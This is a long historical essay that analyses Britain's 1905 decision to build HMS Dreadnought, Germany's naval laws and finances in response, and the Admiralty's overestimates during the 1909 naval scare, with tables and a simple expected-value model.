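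Britain could have prepared while it waited for a rival to move first. The Admiralty could have finished a design, tested turbines in a smaller ship and stockpiled 12-inch guns and turrets, which would have been useful even in battleships of the old type. Portsmouth's performance in 1905–06 suggests that Britain could then have answered a foreign ship quickly. Fisher's defenders cite the speed of British yards, which were faster than anyone else's, as a reason to lead, but that speed would also have made it less risky to follow.

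Ross has two good replies to Brooks. First, British shipyards needed regular orders to keep their men and equipment, so the Admiralty would have been under pressure to build something, and more *Lord Nelsons* would have been a poor use of the money. Second, the three *Invincibles* also had turbines and uniform heavy guns, so foreign navies would have seen most of the same ideas by 1908 even if Britain had never ordered the *Dreadnought*. To hold the new type back, Britain would have had to give up all four ships of the 1905–06 programme.

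### How obsolete the old fleet became

How much Britain lost by going first depended on how much value the older battleships lost. The National Interest makes the usual strong claim that the *Dreadnought* immediately made earlier battleships obsolete and "virtually useless for frontline service". That is reasonable for a duel between two ships.

In early 1907 the only dreadnought in service anywhere was British. If Britain and Germany had fought that year, pre-dreadnoughts would have decided the result, and Britain had far more of them. These older ships lost their value gradually, as other countries completed dreadnoughts. Germany's pre-dreadnoughts lost value too, and Britain's remained as useful against them as before.

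Britain's loss was larger simply because it had more old ships. At the start of 1904 it had 35 more first-class battleships than Germany. Germany was laying down only two or three a year, so it would have needed at least a decade to catch up even if Britain had stopped building. If one dreadnought was worth three of these older ships, Britain's lead was worth about twelve dreadnoughts, which a determined rival could hope to match in a few years.

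Britain would have lost much of this lead sooner or later. Battleships were improving so fast that the *Dreadnought* itself was soon outclassed. *The National Interest* judges that HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, which entered service during the First World War, was about as far ahead of the *Dreadnought* in raw power as the *Dreadnought* had been ahead of the last pre-dreadnoughts. The Japanese and American ships were due in about 1910, so by going first Britain probably devalued its old fleet three or four years early.

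The older ships kept some value even then. During the war the navy stationed a squadron of pre-dreadnoughts on the Thames to deter German battlecruisers from shelling coastal towns, and the *Dreadnought* served for a while as its flagship.

The old ships' reputation mattered as well as their fighting power, because battleships were supposed to deter enemies and reassure voters. People were still debating this in June 1909, when a writer signing himself "Navalis" asked in the *Fortnightly Review* whether only dreadnoughts counted. He thought the Admiralty had been right to choose uniform big guns.

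The Admiralty understood the danger of making its own ships obsolete, which was one reason Fisher's second committee rejected a faster battleship late in 1905. Fisher had the Bos report as proof of foreign interest in fast battleships too, but the committee decided that the leading naval power could safely wait. Brooks thinks the Admiralty should have reached the same decision a year earlier.

### The critics and the replies

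The ship's best-known British critics included Sir William White, a former director of naval construction; Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, a former First Sea Lord; and David Lloyd George, who became Chancellor of the Exchequer in 1908.

Apart from the ship's cost and hasty construction, White's main complaint was about secrecy. He thought it would damage the navy's standing at home, because people who were told nothing would either distrust the Admiralty or lose interest in it. He also thought foreign experts could learn what they needed anyway. If he was right, the head start Britain was paying for would be short.

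Lord Brassey, in his *Naval Annual* for 1905, objected to large battleships in general. Three medium-sized ships cost about the same as two large ones, and he thought the three would always have more firepower. He also complained about "putting so many eggs in the one basket". The technical reply was that the number of guns mattered less than observers' ability to correct their fire, which uniform guns made much easier. Admiral Sir Reginald Custance, a former director of naval intelligence, attacked Fisher's policy in *Blackwood's Magazine* under the name "Barfleur". Fisher called such critics the "syndicate of discontent", and in 1907 he arranged for the naval historian Julian Corbett to answer Custance in a lecture defending speed and heavy guns.

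Richards made the simplest objection, that the Admiralty had in effect scrapped the whole British fleet at the height of its strength. The inevitability argument answers this directly, because if foreign all-big-gun ships were going to devalue the fleet by about 1910 anyway, Britain could not have kept its old lead for long. Richards would have needed to show that a few more years of that lead were worth more than a head start in the new type. That is arguable, since Britain could have used those years to prepare its response.

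Lloyd George criticised the dreadnoughts at a peace meeting in London in July 1908, saying "We did not require them, nobody else was building them", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Universal Peace* (1908). He pointed out that Britain was already overwhelmingly dominant at sea, and that Germany, which relied on its army to prevent invasion, had no equivalent of the two-power standard. He wanted to spend the money on fighting crime, ignorance and disease.

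Lloyd George's claim that nobody else was building such a ship was literally wrong, because Japan had already laid down the *Satsuma* when Britain began the *Dreadnought*. He was right if he meant that no likely enemy was building one. By 1908 he also knew that Germany had joined the race, which ministers could only guess at in 1905.

Those ministers might have found it hard to wait even if they had wanted to. Ross mentions widespread outrage in July 1906 when the government dropped a single battleship from that year's programme. He accepts that the navy was far enough ahead to stop building battleships for a time, but he doubts that Fisher could have won the argument for a pause. This is a reasonable defence of Fisher as a politician, but it does not show that waiting would have made Britain less safe.

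### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how likely a rival's ship had to be for going first to make sense. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain's position is worth 1 if it keeps its old lead because no threatening rival builds the new type. Going first is worth 0.8, because Britain leads in the new type but has devalued its old fleet. Building only after a rival does is worth 0.6.

Let *p* be the chance that a threatening rival builds the ship if Britain holds back. If Britain waits, it gets 0.6 with probability *p* and 1 the rest of the time. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.4*p*. Going first is better when 0.8 is greater than this, which happens when:

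*p* > (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.6) = 50%

If following is worth more, say 0.75 instead of 0.6, the threshold becomes 0.2 / 0.25, or 80%. Before going first, a country that is good at catching up therefore needs to be much more confident that its rival would build anyway.

Going first itself makes the rival build, which complicates the calculation. The probability *p* applies only if Britain holds back. Nobody can estimate it from the number of dreadnoughts Germany built after 1906, because by then Britain had already gone first.

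The value of going first also depends on how the rival reacts. Suppose going first is worth 0.9 if the rival hesitates and 0.7 if it responds at once. If both reactions are equally likely, the average is 0.8, the original figure. If the rival is certain to respond at once, the value falls to 0.7 and the threshold rises from 50% to 75%.

The case for going first also depends on when a rival would build. Suppose a rival is certain to build the ship, but only after five years. Over ten years, a Britain that waits has five years worth 1 and five worth 0.6, an average of 0.8, which is the same as it would have got by going first. So even certainty that a rival will build something eventually may not justify building it now.

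| Assumption | Value of going first | Value of following | Going first pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Britain catches up easily | 0.8 | 0.75 | 80% |
| The rival always responds to a British ship | 0.7 | 0.6 | 75% |
| The rival would wait five years out of ten | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| Falling behind could lose a war | 0.8 | 0.2 | 25% |

Fisher's defenders have to rely on the last row. Britain depended on imported food, so even a short period of weakness at sea might have been a disaster. If following is worth only 0.2, a one-in-three chance that Germany would build first is enough to justify going first. It is hard to believe the risk was so great in 1905, because one or two German dreadnoughts could not have beaten 49 British battleships, and Britain would have been building its own by the time Germany had more. The ironclad race also suggests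 a value for following closer to 0.75.

Germany would probably have built the type within ten years, since American and Japanese ships would have been in service by then. It is much less clear that it would have done so within two or three years. With a few design studies as evidence, it is hard to put that chance above 80%, or even confidently above 50%.

### Why Fisher wanted the ship

All this assumes that the Admiralty built the *Dreadnought* because of what rivals might do. Historians have argued about that since the 1970s.

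In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Admiral Sir John Fisher* (1942), Marder dates the Royal Navy's awakening from the German Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900, with the army's bad experience in the Boer War as a further shock. In his later five-volume history, as Ross summarises it, Marder argues that the Admiralty already saw Germany as the main threat before Fisher took office, and that the *Dreadnought* was the main part of Fisher's plan to meet it.

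Marder worked without some important records. Wright explains that Marder saw some closed Admiralty files in 1938 but not the papers of the Cabinet or the Committee of Imperial Defence, the last of which stayed closed until 1968. Fisher's collection of about 6,000 items was not properly sorted and indexed until 1967–68.

Historians who used the newer material found other motives. Jon Sumida argued in 1989 that the main motive was financial, because Britain could no longer afford every kind of warship in the numbers it thought it needed. Charles Fairbanks directly attacked the inevitability argument in 1991. He thought Fisher mainly wanted fewer types of gun and ammunition, which would save money and improve shooting. He also thought Fisher was more worried about French cruisers raiding British trade than about German battleships.

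Nicholas Lambert went further in 1999, arguing that Fisher planned to defend the British coast with submarines and torpedo craft, which were much cheaper than battleships, and to send squadrons of fast battlecruisers wherever the empire needed them. The battleship *Dreadnought* had only a small place in this plan. Ross suggests that Fisher accepted it only because he could not persuade his colleagues to go straight to the battlecruiser, and Fisher recalled in 1908 that he had been in a minority of one.

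Some contemporary evidence fits this view well, including the preference for armoured cruisers in the 1905–06 estimates. In May 1904 Fisher wrote, "what is the use of Battleships as we have hitherto known them? NONE!" But the phrase "as we have hitherto known them" leaves room for a new kind of battleship, and he proposed one in the same paper.

Matthew Seligmann, who wrote the 1914-1918-online entry on Fisher, thinks that Sumida, Nicholas Lambert and their supporters rely too much on a few statements by Fisher, who often exaggerated, and too little on what he did. Fisher created a new home fleet from the newest battleships and stationed it in the North Sea, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that submarines could guard the coast. Britain built fourteen dreadnoughts while he was First Sea Lord. His early savings came largely from one-off measures such as scrapping old ships and running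 down stores, and by 1909 naval spending was rising again. Christopher Bell has also criticised Nicholas Lambert's account, and the two have exchanged several articles, including a 2013 rejoinder by Bell that Capet summarises.

Navy General Board offers a third reading, that Fisher was moving towards a single fast battleship to replace both types. It also warns that his papers contain so many exaggerations and lies that a selective reader can use them to prove almost anything. His official policy papers, which his colleagues helped to shape, are safer evidence.

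The revisionists seem to have the better explanation of the 1905 programme, which favoured battlecruisers, and Seligmann the better explanation of the fleet Fisher actually created. Selborne's warning to the Cabinet shows that the Admiralty was concerned about the German threat. But the inevitability argument requires the Admiralty to have believed that Germany or another likely enemy was about to build an all-big-gun battleship. A general fear of the German fleet was a reason to want more or better ships, which Britain could have had without being the first to build a dreadnought. If Fisher's main aims were to save money and prepare the way for the battlecruiser, he would have wanted the Dreadnought even if no other country had been planning a similar ship.

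## Germany's response, 1905–1908

By the autumn of 1905, around the time workers at Portsmouth laid the *Dreadnought*'s keel, Tirpitz had decided that Germany would build ships of the same type. He had to redesign his battleships, and no German shipyard began a new one until the summer of 1907. Meanwhile, he asked the Reichstag for six more large cruisers in a 1906 amendment (*Novelle*) to the Navy Law. A second amendment in 1908 raised the building rate from three large ships a year to four. It is hard to say how much of this was a response to Britain, because Tirpitz had planned part of it before he heard of the *Dreadnought*.

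### What Berlin knew in 1905

The German naval attaché in London reported early in 1905 that Britain was planning a new class of battleship. When Selborne presented the estimates that spring, he gave the names *Dreadnought* and *Invincible* but not the design. Tirpitz therefore knew very early that Britain was planning a new type of ship, but he didn't know exactly what it would be.

British secrecy worked better for the battlecruisers than for the *Dreadnought*. According to Hurd, the Germans understood the *Dreadnought* some time before they realised that the *Invincibles* carried the same heavy guns. Germany's programme for 1906–07 still included an armoured cruiser of the older kind, the *Blücher*, whose largest guns were 8.2-inch.

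The German government already feared a British attack when the news arrived. In December 1904 rumours of one became so strong that the German ambassador to London, then in Berlin, had to reassure Emperor Wilhelm II. Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled a threat by Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, that the British navy could strike before anyone across the North Sea had time to read about a declaration of war. In 1905 a dispute with France over Morocco made German opinion angrier. Noack, writing on a German military-history site, finds that a growing number of Germans that autumn thought the navy was asking for too little.

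Tirpitz found some of this enthusiasm unwelcome. He called the publication of *1906*, a novel about a coming war, "highly inopportune". His fleet was still in the danger zone, and he wanted to enlarge it without alarming the British.

Tirpitz discussed the new ships over the summer with his own advisers. He did not consult the Chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, the Foreign Ministry, the Treasury, or the officers who drew up the navy's war plans. Yet Lambi, a historian of German naval planning, concludes that Tirpitz definitely foresaw that relations with Britain would worsen if Germany matched British ship types.

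In November 1905 Tirpitz sent Bülow a long survey of his naval policy. According to the summary in *Obstacles, Success, and Risks* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024), his main aim was a guaranteed rate of three large ships a year indefinitely, and the fleet's chief purpose was to remove "the English threat". He now called it a "defensive fleet", at least for the time being.

Tirpitz also believed that the British knew they had made an expensive mistake and would acknowledge it if Germany followed them without hesitation. Fisher, however, hoped that the *Dreadnought* would make other navies hesitate.

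### Bigger ships and a wider canal

The *Deutschland*-class battleships Germany was building in 1905 displaced about 13,000 tons and carried four 11-inch and fourteen 6.7-inch guns. The *Nassau* class, the first German dreadnoughts, displaced 18,600 tons and carried twelve 11-inch guns. Two of the six turrets stood on each side of the ship, so only eight guns could fire to either side, the same number as on the *Dreadnought*. The Germans kept a secondary armament of twelve 5.9-inch guns. They also kept piston engines, which made the ships a knot or two slower than the British ones. By Hurd's figures, the *Nassau* class had thicker armour than the British *Superb*, a dreadnought of about the same date, with 11 inches on the turrets compared with 8.

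The *Nassaus* were too big for the Kaiser Wilhelm Canal, usually called the Kiel Canal, which let German warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark. German designers had long kept their battleships small enough to use it, which was one reason for the light guns of the 1890s. Germany now had to widen the canal and provide larger locks and docks, and the enlarged canal opened only in June 1914. Until then, the growing dreadnought fleet could not move quickly between the two seas.

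Tirpitz claimed that the Admiralty had built dreadnoughts on the assumption that Germany could not get such large ships through the Kiel Canal. He wrote this after Germany lost the war, in a passage meant to show that Britain had been the aggressor, so it is weak evidence of what the Admiralty intended. But the canal was a handicap for Germany, and Britain had no equivalent problem.

The new type also raised the cost of a battleship proportionally more for Germany than for Britain. A *Nassau* cost about 50 percent more than a *Deutschland*, while the *Dreadnought* cost at most 20 percent more than a *Lord Nelson*. The British increase was smaller because British battleships were already large.

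### How long German building stopped

Germany laid down its last two pre-dreadnoughts, the *Schlesien* and the *Schleswig-Holstein*, before Britain laid down the *Dreadnought*. Hurd writes that after the summer of 1905 Germany laid down no more battleships until July 1907. It began two dreadnoughts that month and two more in August. *Die großen Flotten der Welt* (1908), a review of the world's fleets in the German magazine *Die Grenzboten*, lists only two small cruisers and three auxiliary vessels among the German navy's launches of the previous year. Germany launched the *Nassau* on 7 March 1908.

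The redesign added roughly a year to the usual interval between German battleship orders. Hurd overstates the disruption a little by blaming the whole gap on the confusion that the *Dreadnought* caused. Germany normally ordered two battleships a year, so the next pair would have been due in about the summer of 1906 anyway.

Britain started building its first dreadnought 21 months before Germany did, but its lead in finished ships was 41 months. The *Dreadnought* joined the fleet in December 1906, and the first two *Nassaus* were complete in May 1910. The other 20 months of the lead came from faster construction, since Britain built its ship in 14 months while Germany took 34. Part of that advantage was a one-off, because Portsmouth did not repeat its record building time.

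Britain had a modest lead in numbers at the end of 1907. By Sondhaus's count, it had nine dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had four.

### The Novellen of 1906 and 1908

The Novelle of 1906 had a single clause, which added six large cruisers to the fleet, raising the total from fourteen to twenty. "Large cruiser" was the legal term for armoured cruisers and, later, battlecruisers. The Reichstag had refused Tirpitz the same six ships in 1900.

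The clause did not mention dreadnoughts and did not need to, because German naval laws fixed the number of ships but left their design to the Imperial Naval Office. Tirpitz could therefore get larger ships through higher prices in the yearly budget. The *Marine* entry in the Reichstag's register of debates shows that members first discussed the Novelle together with the 1906 budget and a bill on paying off the Reich's debt. The plans meant spending about 35 per cent more than under the law of 1900, and parties of all kinds objected. After an international conference on Morocco ended badly for Germany in April 1906, nationalist feeling rose, and the Novelle passed easily in May.

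The second Novelle became law on 6 April 1908. According to the Reichstag's register, members passed the government's draft unchanged. The law cut the service life of battleships from twenty-five years to twenty, so that old ships came up for replacement sooner, and set out the new building rate in a schedule. Tirpitz had told the Emperor that the bill would look "as small and harmless as possible".

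Shortening a ship's life seems a minor technical change, but it permanently raises the number of ships a navy must build. In a fleet of fixed size, the number of new ships needed each year is the number in the fleet divided by the years each one serves. Under the law of 1900, with 38 battleships serving twenty-five years and 14 large cruisers serving twenty, the rate was:

38/25 + 14/20 = 1.52 + 0.70 = 2.22 ships a year

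The same calculation for the later laws gives the last column of this table.

| Law | Battleships | Large cruisers | Battleship life | Large ships needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 38 | 14 | 25 years | 2.2 |
| 1906 | 38 | 20 | 25 years | 2.5 |
| 1908 | 38 | 20 | 20 years | 2.9 |
| 1912 | 41 | 20 | 20 years | 3.05 |

Each Novelle brought Tirpitz closer to a permanent rate of three large ships a year, and the last one, in 1912, reached it.

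The law of 1908 also allowed the navy to build the twenty large cruisers as battlecruisers. Sondhaus therefore credits it with raising the planned number of capital ships from 38 to 58, although the total number of ships set by law did not change.

In some accounts, the building rate was to settle at three ships a year after 1911, but Hurd and Sondhaus both give a schedule of four a year from 1908 to 1911 and two a year from 1912 to 1917. That makes 28 ships in ten years, two fewer than a steady three a year would produce. The schedule therefore moved construction from later years to earlier ones.

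Tirpitz wanted three battleships a year, but the law itself would require that rate only after 1917. In Hansard (1911), an MP asked whether it would automatically require three a year from then on, as the German writer Count Reventlow maintained. The Admiralty's spokesman explained that the twenty-year replacement period ran from the first payment for the old ship to the first payment for its replacement, so the replacements for the ships of 1898 would fall due in 1918. Tirpitz never meant to let the rate drop to two in the meantime. He planned to fill the gap with another Novelle, as he confirmed in his memoirs, which Sondhaus cites.

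### Bülow and the money

Germany paid for this fleet largely with borrowed money. Seligmann and Epkenhans put the Reich's debt at about 2.3 billion marks in 1900, 3.2 billion in 1905 and 4.8 billion in 1910. The yearly naval budget rose from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909, mainly because of the change to dreadnoughts.

Germany was rich enough to afford more, but its central government had trouble taxing that wealth. The Reich lived on tariffs, indirect taxes and contributions from the German states. Bülow wanted a direct tax on inheritances, but landowners strongly opposed it, and the parties he relied on could not agree on a wider reform. Until 1908 the government charged 6 per cent of the fleet's value to the ordinary budget each year. That year the Reichstag's budget committee asked for a higher percentage, because battleships now had a shorter service life and would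 be replaced sooner.

Bülow had supported the fleet for a decade, but by 1908 he doubted that Germany could pay for both a strong army and a strong navy. Britain had settled its disputes with France and, in 1907, with Russia, so Germany now had reason to spend more on its army. Count Metternich, the ambassador in London, reported that the fleet was turning Britain against Germany. Bülow asked Tirpitz whether Germany would be safe if Britain attacked before the fleet was ready. He also suggested relying more on mines, submarines and coastal guns, an idea that several admirals shared. Tirpitz would not tolerate the idea and secured the Emperor's support against it.

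In December 1908 Bülow proposed a slower schedule. Germany would build three ships a year until 1914 and then two, instead of four a year for the next three years and two a year for the six after that. Sondhaus notes that Germany would still have built 24 ships over the nine years, with only three of them postponed. Tirpitz rejected the proposal as a "humiliation". He also argued that Germany had already spent too much to stop, and that the political coalition behind the fleet might react unpredictably if the government gave up.

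A meeting of Germany's civilian and naval leaders in June 1909 did not settle the disagreement. Bülow resigned in July after his tax reform failed. The navy was only part of the reason, since he had also lost the Emperor's confidence over an embarrassing interview Wilhelm gave to the *Daily Telegraph*. His successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, inherited the debts and the quarrel with Tirpitz.

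### Was Germany reacting to Britain?

In a simple action-reaction race, each side builds because the other has built. The timing of the German decisions fits this only in part.

Tirpitz's demand for more ships came before the *Dreadnought*. Lambi explains that under the law of 1900 the number of new keels would have fallen to two in 1906, so Tirpitz needed a new law by then to keep the rate at three. He had told the Reichstag in 1901–02 that the first increase would come in 1906. The Imperial Naval Office approved the request for six large cruisers in February 1905, a month before Britain published its estimates. Hurd's table of programmes shows three large German ships in every year from 1901–02 to 1907–08, a number that Britain's decision to build the *Dreadnought* did not change.

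Tirpitz's domestic aims explain why he cared so much about a steady building rate. According to Seligmann and Epkenhans, his main method was to limit the Reichstag's control over naval spending by fixing the programme in law. Epkenhans (2004), in *Schlachtflottenbau und Werftindustrie 1897-1914*, adds that he also hoped the prestige of a powerful fleet and general prosperity would cushion the social upheaval of rapid industrialisation. British restraint would not have removed either motive. But *The Naval Route to the Abyss*, a documentary history of the race, stresses that his plan had to fit both the capacity of German industry and the Reichstag's willingness to pay.

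Britain's decision does seem to have changed the type of ship Germany built. Germany was still beginning pre-dreadnoughts in 1905, but after learning what Britain was doing, it stopped, redesigned its battleships and widened the Kiel Canal. Tirpitz had good reasons not to build bigger ships first. They would not fit the canal, they made it harder to get money from the Reichstag, and they were likely to alarm the British while his fleet was still weak. But German designers had sketched all-big-gun ships since 1904, and Lambi mentions that the Naval Office was considering new models of battleship when it planned the Novelle. Germany might therefore have moved to larger ships gradually, though it seems unlikely that it would have moved first, or so abruptly.

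The rise to four ships a year in 1908 is harder to classify. Hurd, writing in wartime Britain, says that the Germans began preparing the law as soon as they understood the *Dreadnought* policy. But British programmes had fallen from four capital ships in 1905–06 to three in each of the next two years, so Germany was not simply following the British rate. Seligmann and Epkenhans call the increase quite surprising, since Tirpitz had asked for only three in his 1905 memorandum.

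The *Dreadnought* probably also contributed by making it easier for Germany to catch up. At the end of 1907 Germany was only about five dreadnoughts behind, and four extra ships over four years could close most of that gap if Britain did not respond.

British restraint could have slowed the race if Germany was reacting to Britain, but it would only have helped Tirpitz catch up if he was carrying out a fixed plan. On the number of ships, the evidence supports the second view. Tirpitz sped up while British programmes were shrinking, and he refused to slow down even when his own Chancellor offered a schedule under which he would not have lost a single ship. Restraint might have strengthened Bülow's argument, but Bönker shows that Tirpitz could in practice veto any naval agreement that Germany's civilian leaders wanted.

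Restraint over the type of ship had a better chance. Without conceding anything or signing an agreement, Tirpitz could have gone on building *Deutschlands*, at least until the Japanese and American ships were ready in about 1910. *Deutschlands* fitted the Kiel Canal and strained his budget less. Britain would still have faced three new German ships a year, but they would have been pre-dreadnoughts, of which it already had far more than Germany.

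## British restraint and the 1909 naval scare

For three years after 1905, Britain limited the number of capital ships it ordered, but not their type. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 cut its inherited programme and offered to cut further if other countries did the same. In 1909 it instead planned eight ships at once, because the Admiralty had persuaded it that Germany was building ahead of its published timetable.

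### The Cawdor memorandum and the Liberal cuts

Lord Cawdor issued a statement of Admiralty policy on 30 November 1905, days before the Conservatives left office. Its main point, according to a press cable in *Our British Navy*, from the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, was that Britain's strategic needs required four large armoured ships a year. The opposition later judged the Liberals by this number. Reginald McKenna, who became First Lord in 1908, replied that the statement had fixed the programme for only one year (Hansard, 1909). Asquith called the statement an electioneering pamphlet.

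The Liberals wanted to save money for social reform. On 27 July 1906 Edmund Robertson, the Admiralty's spokesman in the Commons, announced that the navy would lay down three dreadnoughts that year instead of four. According to Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1906–7* (1906), he also cut the ocean-going destroyers from five to two and the submarines from twelve to eight. The full cost of the programme fell from about £9.3 million to £6.8 million.

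Robertson said that the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Board of Admiralty, had recommended the cuts. Arthur Lee, now in opposition, was unimpressed because he thought Sea Lords adapted their advice to politics and would resign only to prevent a disaster. Robertson also argued, more convincingly, that foreign navies had made less progress than the Admiralty had expected. This was true of Germany, where no yard would begin a dreadnought for another year.

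The table counts only dreadnoughts and battlecruisers. Germany also ordered three large ships of older types in 1905–06 and one, the *Blücher*, in 1906–07.

| Programme year | Cawdor's rate | Britain | Germany | Running totals, Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 and 0 |
| 1906–07 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 and 2 |
| 1907–08 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 and 5 |
| 1908–09 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 12 and 9 |
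| 1909–10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 20 and 13 |

The first two cuts did little harm to Britain's position, since its lead in total ships ordered was five in both years. The lead fell to three in 1908–09, when Britain ordered two ships and Germany four.

### The offer at The Hague

Robertson also announced an offer for the following year. Britain wanted the international peace conference due to meet at The Hague in 1907 to discuss reducing armaments. To show good faith, it would plan only two capital ships for 1907–08 and start them late in the year. If the conference failed to agree on reductions, Britain would build a third.

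Germany refused to consider a reduction, the conference produced no limit on armaments, and Britain built the third ship. Asquith later told the Commons that the German government had formally assured Britain, more than once, that its programme depended only on its own needs and that it would build the same number of ships whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none (Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909)).

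The offer gave Germany little reason to change its mind. Germany would face one extra British ship if it refused, but to accept it would have to amend a Navy Law that Tirpitz had designed to prevent reductions, while Britain kept a large lead in the new type. Lee had warned in 1906 that influential people abroad suspected Britain of trying to restrict the legitimate growth of its rivals. He also pointed out that the Secretary for War, Richard Haldane, had promised to lead the way in disarmament while announcing a larger force for service overseas than Britain had ever had. No one had explained who would decide the proper size of each navy or how to enforce the decision.

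Arthur Balfour, now leader of the opposition, claimed in 1909 that Germany had used the time Britain wasted on these hopes to build slips, docks and machinery. But much of this expansion began earlier. Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that Krupp, the main German maker of heavy guns, spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. The Admiralty knew about this expansion in 1905, before the Liberals had cut anything.

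The cuts probably made little difference to the Novelle of 1908 either. The deepest cut, to two ships, came in the spring 1908 estimates, when the Reichstag was about to pass the law, so only the earlier cuts could have influenced it. If Britain had kept to four ships a year, it would have ordered twelve by the end of the 1907–08 programme instead of ten, against Germany's five. Two more British ships would hardly have changed a German schedule that ran to 1917.

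Asquith had a political reason to report that Germany would build the same fleet whatever Britain did, since this excused his failure to get an agreement. But his report is consistent with Tirpitz's refusal to accept even the slower schedule that Bülow proposed in December 1908. Britain's cuts may have made it look easier for Germany to catch up, but there is no good evidence that they caused Germany to try.

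### Early contracts in Germany

The British naval attachés in Berlin had been reporting on German shipyards for years. In October 1906 Commander Philip Dumas estimated that the yards, working at full capacity, could build nine battleships and three battlecruisers in two years and nine months. This did not alarm London at first, because a dreadnought's guns and turrets took longer to make than its hull. London lost that reassurance when Krupp expanded its capacity to make them. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany would be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six a year, each finished in two years.

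Slade was estimating what Germany could build, and he had no evidence yet that it would. In late July, rumours spread in Berlin that the navy would start a battleship early. Dumas was then about to return home, and he later recalled telling Fisher in August that the Germans were "slightly anticipating dates" for two ships so that the yards could keep their workers during a slump. Fisher did pass a similar report to McKenna on 14 August, with the same explanation.

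On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships of the 1909 programme to builders. The contracts were not due until April. Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story and reported in November that materials were being collected. The Schichau yard in Danzig repeatedly refused to let him in, which made him more suspicious.

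In February 1909 Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who ran much of the arms firm Vickers, went to see the German shipyards himself. Schichau turned him away too, so he walked out on the rough ice in front of the yard and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, on a slip that a small cruiser had just left. At Blohm & Voss in Hamburg he found no extra warships, but the plating shop seemed busier than its known orders could explain. Dawson also told the Admiralty that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which was used in armour and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

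### Four ships, six or eight

In December 1908 the Admiralty proposed at least six new dreadnoughts. McKenna supported the demand, although Asquith had appointed him largely to resist the navy's requests for money. On 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords signed a joint statement attesting that Germany was accelerating its shipbuilding, and made it known that they would all resign if the Cabinet ignored them. The Admiralty later raised its demand to eight.

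David Lloyd George, Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Winston Churchill, President of the Board of Trade, led the ministers who opposed a large programme. Lloyd George dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". Churchill accused Fisher of pressing the attachés for whatever figures he needed, according to Spartacus Educational's *Dreadnoughts and the First World War*.

Asquith found a compromise in February. The estimates for 1909–10 would pay for four ships, two to begin in July and two in November. The government would also ask for power to order guns, turrets and armour for four more ships, which it could lay down on 1 April 1910 if German building made them necessary. Lloyd George and Churchill had to find money for only four ships that year, while the Admiralty could start early on the parts that took longest. Balfour complained that Parliament was being asked to approve the later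 ships without voting any money for them.

The compromise was a sensible response to uncertain intelligence because it shortened the time Britain would need to react without committing it to the extra ships. The campaign for eight demanded an immediate order, which would have committed Britain to those ships despite the uncertainty.

### The forecasts of March 1909

The estimates McKenna presented on 16 March came to £35.1 million, an increase of £2.8 million. He told the Commons that Germany had begun collecting materials and making guns for four ships of its next programme. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 9 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in early 1911, but now thought it might have 13 during that year. If Germany hurried the following four ships as well, it would have 17 by April 1912. Britain would have 16 by then, or 20 if it built the four contingent ships.

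Balfour's forecasts were worse. He believed Germany had laid down eight ships in 1908, and calculated that eight more in 1909 would give it 21 by April 1912, and another four at the beginning of April 1910 would make 25. McKenna objected that German yards could not build so many. Balfour told the House that the question was now whether Britain could keep even a one-power standard in these ships, rather than a two-power standard.

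| Forecast or result | German dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| Earlier British calculations | 13 |
| McKenna, if Germany accelerated its next programme | 17 |
| Balfour, if Germany laid down eight ships in 1909 | 21 |
| Balfour, with four more in April 1910 | 25 |
| Number Germany had | 10 |

Seligmann notes that Germany did not reach 21 ships until after the First World War began. Even the earlier British figure of 13 was three too high.

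The speeches had an immediate effect. A cable in Papers Past reported that most Labour members and most MPs on a committee for reducing armaments were wavering in their plan to vote against the increase. The Spectator (1909) found the government's forecasts so confused and tentative that it declined to go into them.

Comparing only the newest ships made the threat look much greater. McKenna said that Britain had about fifty battleships fit for the fighting line, and that the *Dreadnought* had shortened the lives of the older ones without making them obsolete. If the House had counted all battleships, four more German ships would not have seemed alarming, but they could put Germany ahead by 17 to 16 in dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, a problem Britain had helped create with its 1905 decision to build the *Dreadnought*.

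### How the Admiralty got it wrong

At the end of March Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that in the autumn of 1908 he had promised contracts for two ships. Schichau would build the battleship *Oldenburg*, and Blohm & Voss the battlecruiser *Goeben*. He said he had done it to get a better price, and that the yards would receive no money until the Reichstag voted it. If Schichau had started early to keep its workmen, he said, that was its own decision. He expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909.

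The Admiralty was therefore right that Germany had promised contracts early and that a yard had begun work, but it inferred that the two ships would be finished early, and neither was. It also mistook two early contracts for an acceleration of the whole four-ship programme. According to a July 1912 newspaper article in Papers Past, McKenna admitted under questioning in 1909 that he knew Germany had laid down one of the four ships and had not laid down two others, but did not know about the fourth.

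The larger mistake was about building time. McKenna and Balfour assumed in their forecasts that Germany could build a ship in two years, but German yards needed 36 to 40 months. A ship therefore had to be under construction by about April 1909 to be ready in April 1912. Germany's programmes up to 1909–10 contained only 13 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers, so it could not have had more than 13 ready by that date, however many it ordered in later programmes.

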